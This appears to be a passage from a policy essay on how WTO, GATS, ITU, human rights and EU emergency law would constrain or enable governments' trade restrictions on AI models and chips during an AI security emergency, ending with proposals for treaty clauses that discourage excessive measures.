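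### Would a declaration restrain governments or help them?

A declaration could help a government most with the first question. The General Assembly resolutions that the transit panel relied on were not binding, so a non-binding AI declaration could also serve as evidence. But any government could cite it, so a country that had suffered no attacks could use it to keep out a competitor's products.

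The United States has argued for a definition so broad that a declaration might satisfy it without further evidence. *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023) quotes the US submission in the steel dispute, which counted unexpected danger or conflict in political or economic contact between nations that needed urgent attention. The panel on Russia treated other countries' sanctions as a sign of how grave the situation was, and by that reasoning each new AI embargo would make the next one easier to defend.

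But an emergency in computer networks isn't automatically an emergency in relations between states. The steel panel considered G7 and OECD statements and still found no emergency in international relations. If all three host governments in the stolen-weights case promptly switched off the servers, their relations with the victims might be good, which would make an embargo harder to justify. If the rival refused, tension would rise, and a panel would be more likely to accept the exception.

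The advice attached to a declaration could restrain governments at the third and fourth questions. Suppose the advice was that the danger came from copies on named servers and that a general chip embargo would not remove them. A government that imposed an embargo anyway would have to explain what it was protecting and how. It might still succeed, because plausibility is an easy standard to meet and fewer chips mean fewer places to run copies.

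Advice would count for more under Article XX, where panels consider milder alternatives. It can matter even more when a treaty gives it legal weight, as a dispute over bird flu shows. India banned poultry products from any country that reported the disease, even in its mild form, whereas the World Organisation for Animal Health recommended narrower restrictions. The United States complained, and India lost on appeal in 2015. The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal health makes the animal health organisation's standards a benchmark and requires governments to justify stricter measures scientifically. No WTO agreement gives AI recommendations the same status.

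The declaration's finding of an emergency would mostly help governments that want to restrict trade, while its advice would help those that object. Under the security exception, the finding probably matters more, because the government invoking the exception decides what is necessary. Drafters could make the finding harder to use this way by describing a technical emergency, naming the servers or model versions involved, and stating that the finding is not a judgment about relations between states. A panel could ignore that statement, but a government could no longer quote the declaration as if it had made such a judgment. The Security Council could hardly include the same disclaimer in a finding under Article 39, because it would be finding a threat to peace.

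### Services, and the right to cut communications

A ban on a foreign chatbot falls mainly under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Under this treaty, each country lists the service sectors it will open to foreigners and any limits it wants to keep. It cannot cap the number of suppliers in a sector it has fully opened. In 2005 the WTO's appeal judges treated an American ban on online gambling from abroad as a quota of zero, and a ban on an AI service could count as one too.

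That argument works only if a chatbot belongs to a sector the country has opened, such as data processing. Most lists of opened sectors date from before modern AI. But in 2009 the appeal judges read China's commitment on distributing sound recordings as covering online distribution, so an old commitment can extend to newer technology.

The exceptions in GATS allow many reasonable bans. A government can act to protect public order if it faces a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. It can also enforce its privacy and safety laws. Governments could probably defend the earlier bans on Grok and DeepSeek on one of these grounds. In the gambling case, the judges accepted that the United States had a legitimate moral concern but ruled against it because its law appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races. A country that blocked a foreign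 model over a fault but left a domestic model with the same fault online would have a similar problem.

The GATS security exception has the same phrase about an emergency in international relations as GATT's, so a declaration could help a government under either agreement.

Trade law restrains a country less when it withholds an AI service from foreigners than when it bans one, because GATS has no equivalent of GATT's ban on export restrictions. Its market-access rules protect foreign suppliers who want to sell in a country, but not foreign customers who want to buy from it. The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models would therefore have been hard to challenge under GATS, even before the United States mentioned security. Withholding a model could nevertheless do more harm than a ban to hospitals that need the model for defence.

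Telecommunications law is even more permissive. The Constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications networks, lets states cut off private communications that appear dangerous to their security or contrary to their laws, public order or decency. Article 35 also lets a state suspend international telecommunications, entirely or for particular routes or kinds of traffic. The state must immediately notify the other members through the ITU's Secretary-General, but it doesn't need their approval. These powers would let a government block traffic from the thieves' servers, but they would also let it block far more than that.

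### Why a losing government can ignore the ruling

A WTO panel's report becomes binding only when the members adopt it, which they do almost automatically unless a party to the dispute appeals. The Appellate Body, which hears appeals, has had too few judges to take new cases since December 2019 because the United States blocks appointments. An appeal therefore delays the report's adoption indefinitely.

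On 24 November 2026, 132 members proposed filling the Appellate Body vacancies for the 102nd time, and the United States refused again, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States complains that the judges had been creating obligations that members never accepted. That complaint is serious, but the deadlock protects every government that loses a case, whether or not the panel made that mistake.

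The Third World Network reported that, after the steel rulings, a US official said the WTO had "no authority to second-guess" a member's response to security threats. The United States then appealed. *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports* explains that the appeal put the disputes on hold indefinitely and left the United States under no duty to change the tariffs.

In March 2026 the United States went further and asked WTO members, in its *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), to agree on a new reading of the security exceptions. Panels would note that a government had invoked the exception but would not review it, according to *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026). Any government could then end a case by invoking the exception. The proposal looks unlikely to pass, because Kho, McNamara and colleagues, in *The Conundrum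 of the Essential Security Exception*, find the United States largely alone in holding that each government alone decides when the exception applies. The WTO's General Council also made no decisions on reform at a two-day meeting this autumn, as Law360 reported in *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

China has already challenged American chip controls at the WTO. It requested consultations, the first stage of a dispute, on 12 December 2022, and the WTO still listed the case at that stage at the end of the month. A country can normally ask for a panel after 60 days, but China doesn't appear to have done so. If China had won, the United States would have appealed and China would have got no relief, whereas China's controls on rare earths led Washington to negotiate.

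To get round the deadlock, China, the EU, Japan, Britain and others have agreed to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators. A Chinese complaint about a European ban on Chinese models could therefore reach a final ruling. The United States, which supplies most of the leading models and designs most of the chips, hasn't joined.

Even a working appeals system would be too slow for an emergency. Ukraine waited about two and a half years from its first request to the panel's report, and China waited more than four and a half in the steel case. Under a WTO ruling, a government also generally has to change its measure in future but does not have to compensate exporters for past losses. Rulings are more useful against restrictions that outlive an emergency than against those imposed in its first week.

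### Human rights and the plea of necessity

Human rights law protects the people who lose access to a service. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees the freedom to seek and receive information "regardless of frontiers". Governments can restrict that freedom by law when necessary for aims such as national security, public order or the rights of others. The UN committee that monitors the covenant said in 2011 that restrictions on websites should generally target specific content, and that generic bans on particular sites and systems are incompatible with the covenant.

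The European Court of Human Rights applied a similar principle in 2012. A Turkish court had blocked all of Google Sites, a free website-hosting service, to stop access to one page that allegedly insulted the country's founder. The block also cut off a doctoral student's academic site. The judges found a violation, partly because the Turkish court had not considered a narrower measure. Blocking an AI model's image generator during a deepfake crisis would be easier to defend than blocking every service from its developer.

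In an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, a state can temporarily suspend this freedom. It has to proclaim the emergency officially and notify the other parties to the covenant, so an international body's declaration could support the state's decision but not replace it. China has signed but not ratified the covenant. The covenant would also give little protection to foreigners whom a supplier cuts off, because a state's duties are mainly to people on its own territory or under its control.

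A state that has broken an obligation can sometimes plead necessity, a defence in the general law on states' responsibility for wrongful acts. It must show that breaking the rule was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The defence fails if the breach seriously damaged another state's essential interests or if the state pleading necessity contributed to the situation.

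The International Court of Justice applied these conditions strictly in 1997. Hungary had abandoned work on a joint dam project with Czechoslovakia because it feared environmental damage. The judges accepted that the environment could be an essential interest, but found that the danger was not imminent and that Hungary had other ways to deal with it. The 1967 *Torrey Canyon* oil spill is a better example for an emergency. The tanker ran aground off Cornwall and began spilling oil. After attempts to save the ship failed, Britain bombed the wreck, which lay outside its territorial waters, to burn the remaining oil, and no government protested.

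Germany and the Netherlands have both said that necessity could in principle justify an operation against computers abroad. In the stolen-weights case, the United States might invoke necessity to defend deleting copies from a server in the rival's territory. A declaration would help to prove the peril. But if it also recommended asking the rival to switch the server off, the United States would have to show that it had asked, or that there was no time to ask. Moderate international advice would therefore limit necessity more than any other defence. Necessity would almost never justify an embargo on the rival's whole economy, because there would almost always be another way to stop one server.

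### Clauses that could discourage excess measures

None of these bodies of law can reliably stop an excess measure while the emergency lasts. Drafters could make such measures less attractive by writing conditions into the declaration, or into an agreement that governments sign beforehand.

The declaration should list the measures it advises against. In the stolen-weights case, it could advise governments not to suspend the developer's own service for vetted defenders, not to ban other American models, and not to stop chip deliveries to a country that was switching off the servers. Such a list would be more useful than a general appeal for restraint because a hospital or exporter could cite the exact line. But a list alone is not enough. The WHO advised against general travel and trade bans during the Ebola epidemic in 2014, and dozens of countries restricted travel anyway.

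Governments that go further should have to give reasons and evidence, as they already do for some extra health measures under the IHR. If the evidence is secret intelligence, a government could show it to a small group of cleared foreign experts. Some governments would refuse even this, and other countries would then have grounds to treat the measure as commercially motivated until they saw better evidence.

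An expiry date matters because trade law does not settle how long a restriction can continue after an emergency ends. The panel on Russia asked when the government had introduced its measures, all of which dated from the emergency, and did not have to decide how long they could outlast it. An agreement could limit extra measures to 14 days, require fresh evidence for each renewal, and end them all when the declaration ended.

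Review has to be much faster than a WTO case. Three technical experts from uninvolved countries could publish an opinion within ten days on whether a restriction addressed the stated danger. They wouldn't need the power to overturn the restriction. WTO members already question one another's food and animal-health restrictions in a committee, where they have raised several hundred concerns since 1995 and reported many resolved, most without a formal dispute. Similar questioning could embarrass a government into narrowing an AI ban, although it would have little effect on a great power that had decided to cut off a rival.

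Under these clauses, governments would get nothing in return for holding back. Promising access to fixes would give them a reason to comply. A country that reported an incident and followed the recommendations would receive security updates, expert help and continued access to defensive models. This would matter most to the country with the large data centre and no AI agency, which otherwise has little to gain from admitting that the thieves are there.

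The WHO has a similar bargain for influenza. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending it bird flu samples, complaining that foreign companies used such samples to make vaccines Indonesia couldn't afford. Governments responded in 2011 with a framework that links sharing viruses to sharing benefits. Under this framework, which isn't a treaty, the WHO signs binding contracts with manufacturers, which have promised it about a tenth of their future pandemic vaccine production. An AI body could sign similar contracts with developers before any emergency. The developers' home governments would have to promise not to block delivery, because otherwise an export order like the one in June could suddenly cut off the benefit.

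A government that ignored the recommendations should still get basic security updates. Attackers can use its unpatched computers to reach everyone else, so withholding the updates would punish the countries that had complied. The government could instead lose paid expert help and early access to new defensive tools.

These clauses would set a maximum response, which could go into the same agreement as the minimum that Just Security proposes.

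### The European Union's binding version

The EU has turned some of these ideas into law. Its *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act* (2024) responds to the early weeks of COVID-19, when member states blocked one another's supplies and closed borders without coordination. The act has applied since 29 May 2026, according to Eurovent's *Single market safeguards*.

The Council, where member governments vote, can activate an emergency mode for up to six months at a time on a proposal from the Commission. The Council can also list goods and services essential to the response. The act's preamble mentions large-scale cyberattacks as a possible trigger, so a serious AI incident could qualify if it severely disrupted trade or movement within the EU.

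Once the emergency mode is active, member states may not respond by restricting free movement without a time limit. They also may not ban exports of the listed goods and services to other EU countries, or discriminate between EU companies by where they are based. If the Council had listed an AI tool for repairing hospital software, France could not reserve a French company's version for French hospitals. Many American developers serve Europe through Irish subsidiaries, which might be able to rely on the rule against discrimination.

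The act has large gaps for AI. It excludes semiconductors and leaves national security to each member state. Governments must send the Commission their reasons and supporting data only when they restrict the movement of people, so a ban on an AI service would not trigger that duty. The act also protects trade inside the EU but does not prevent the EU from restricting exports to other countries. In March 2020, Germany lifted its ban on mask exports after the EU had introduced controls on exports to non-EU countries. Members of an AI club might likewise keep supplying one another while cutting off other countries.

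Other international bodies would struggle to copy the act because they lack the institutions that enforce it. The Commission can take a government to the EU's Court of Justice, which can order the government to suspend a measure before the final judgment. In 2021 the court fined Poland €500,000 a day for keeping a coal mine running in defiance of such an order. Companies can also ask national courts to set aside a restriction that breaks EU law. Member states accept this enforcement because they benefit from the single market every day. The United States and China have no comparable relationship, and both would probably claim that AI is a matter of national security.

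A smaller group of countries could adopt the prohibitions without a court. In April 2020 Singapore and New Zealand promised not to restrict exports of medical supplies and other essential goods to each other, and invited other countries to join. A similar agreement for AI could cover security updates, defensive models and the computing power needed to run them. It would work best if the United States joined, because most of those tools are American.
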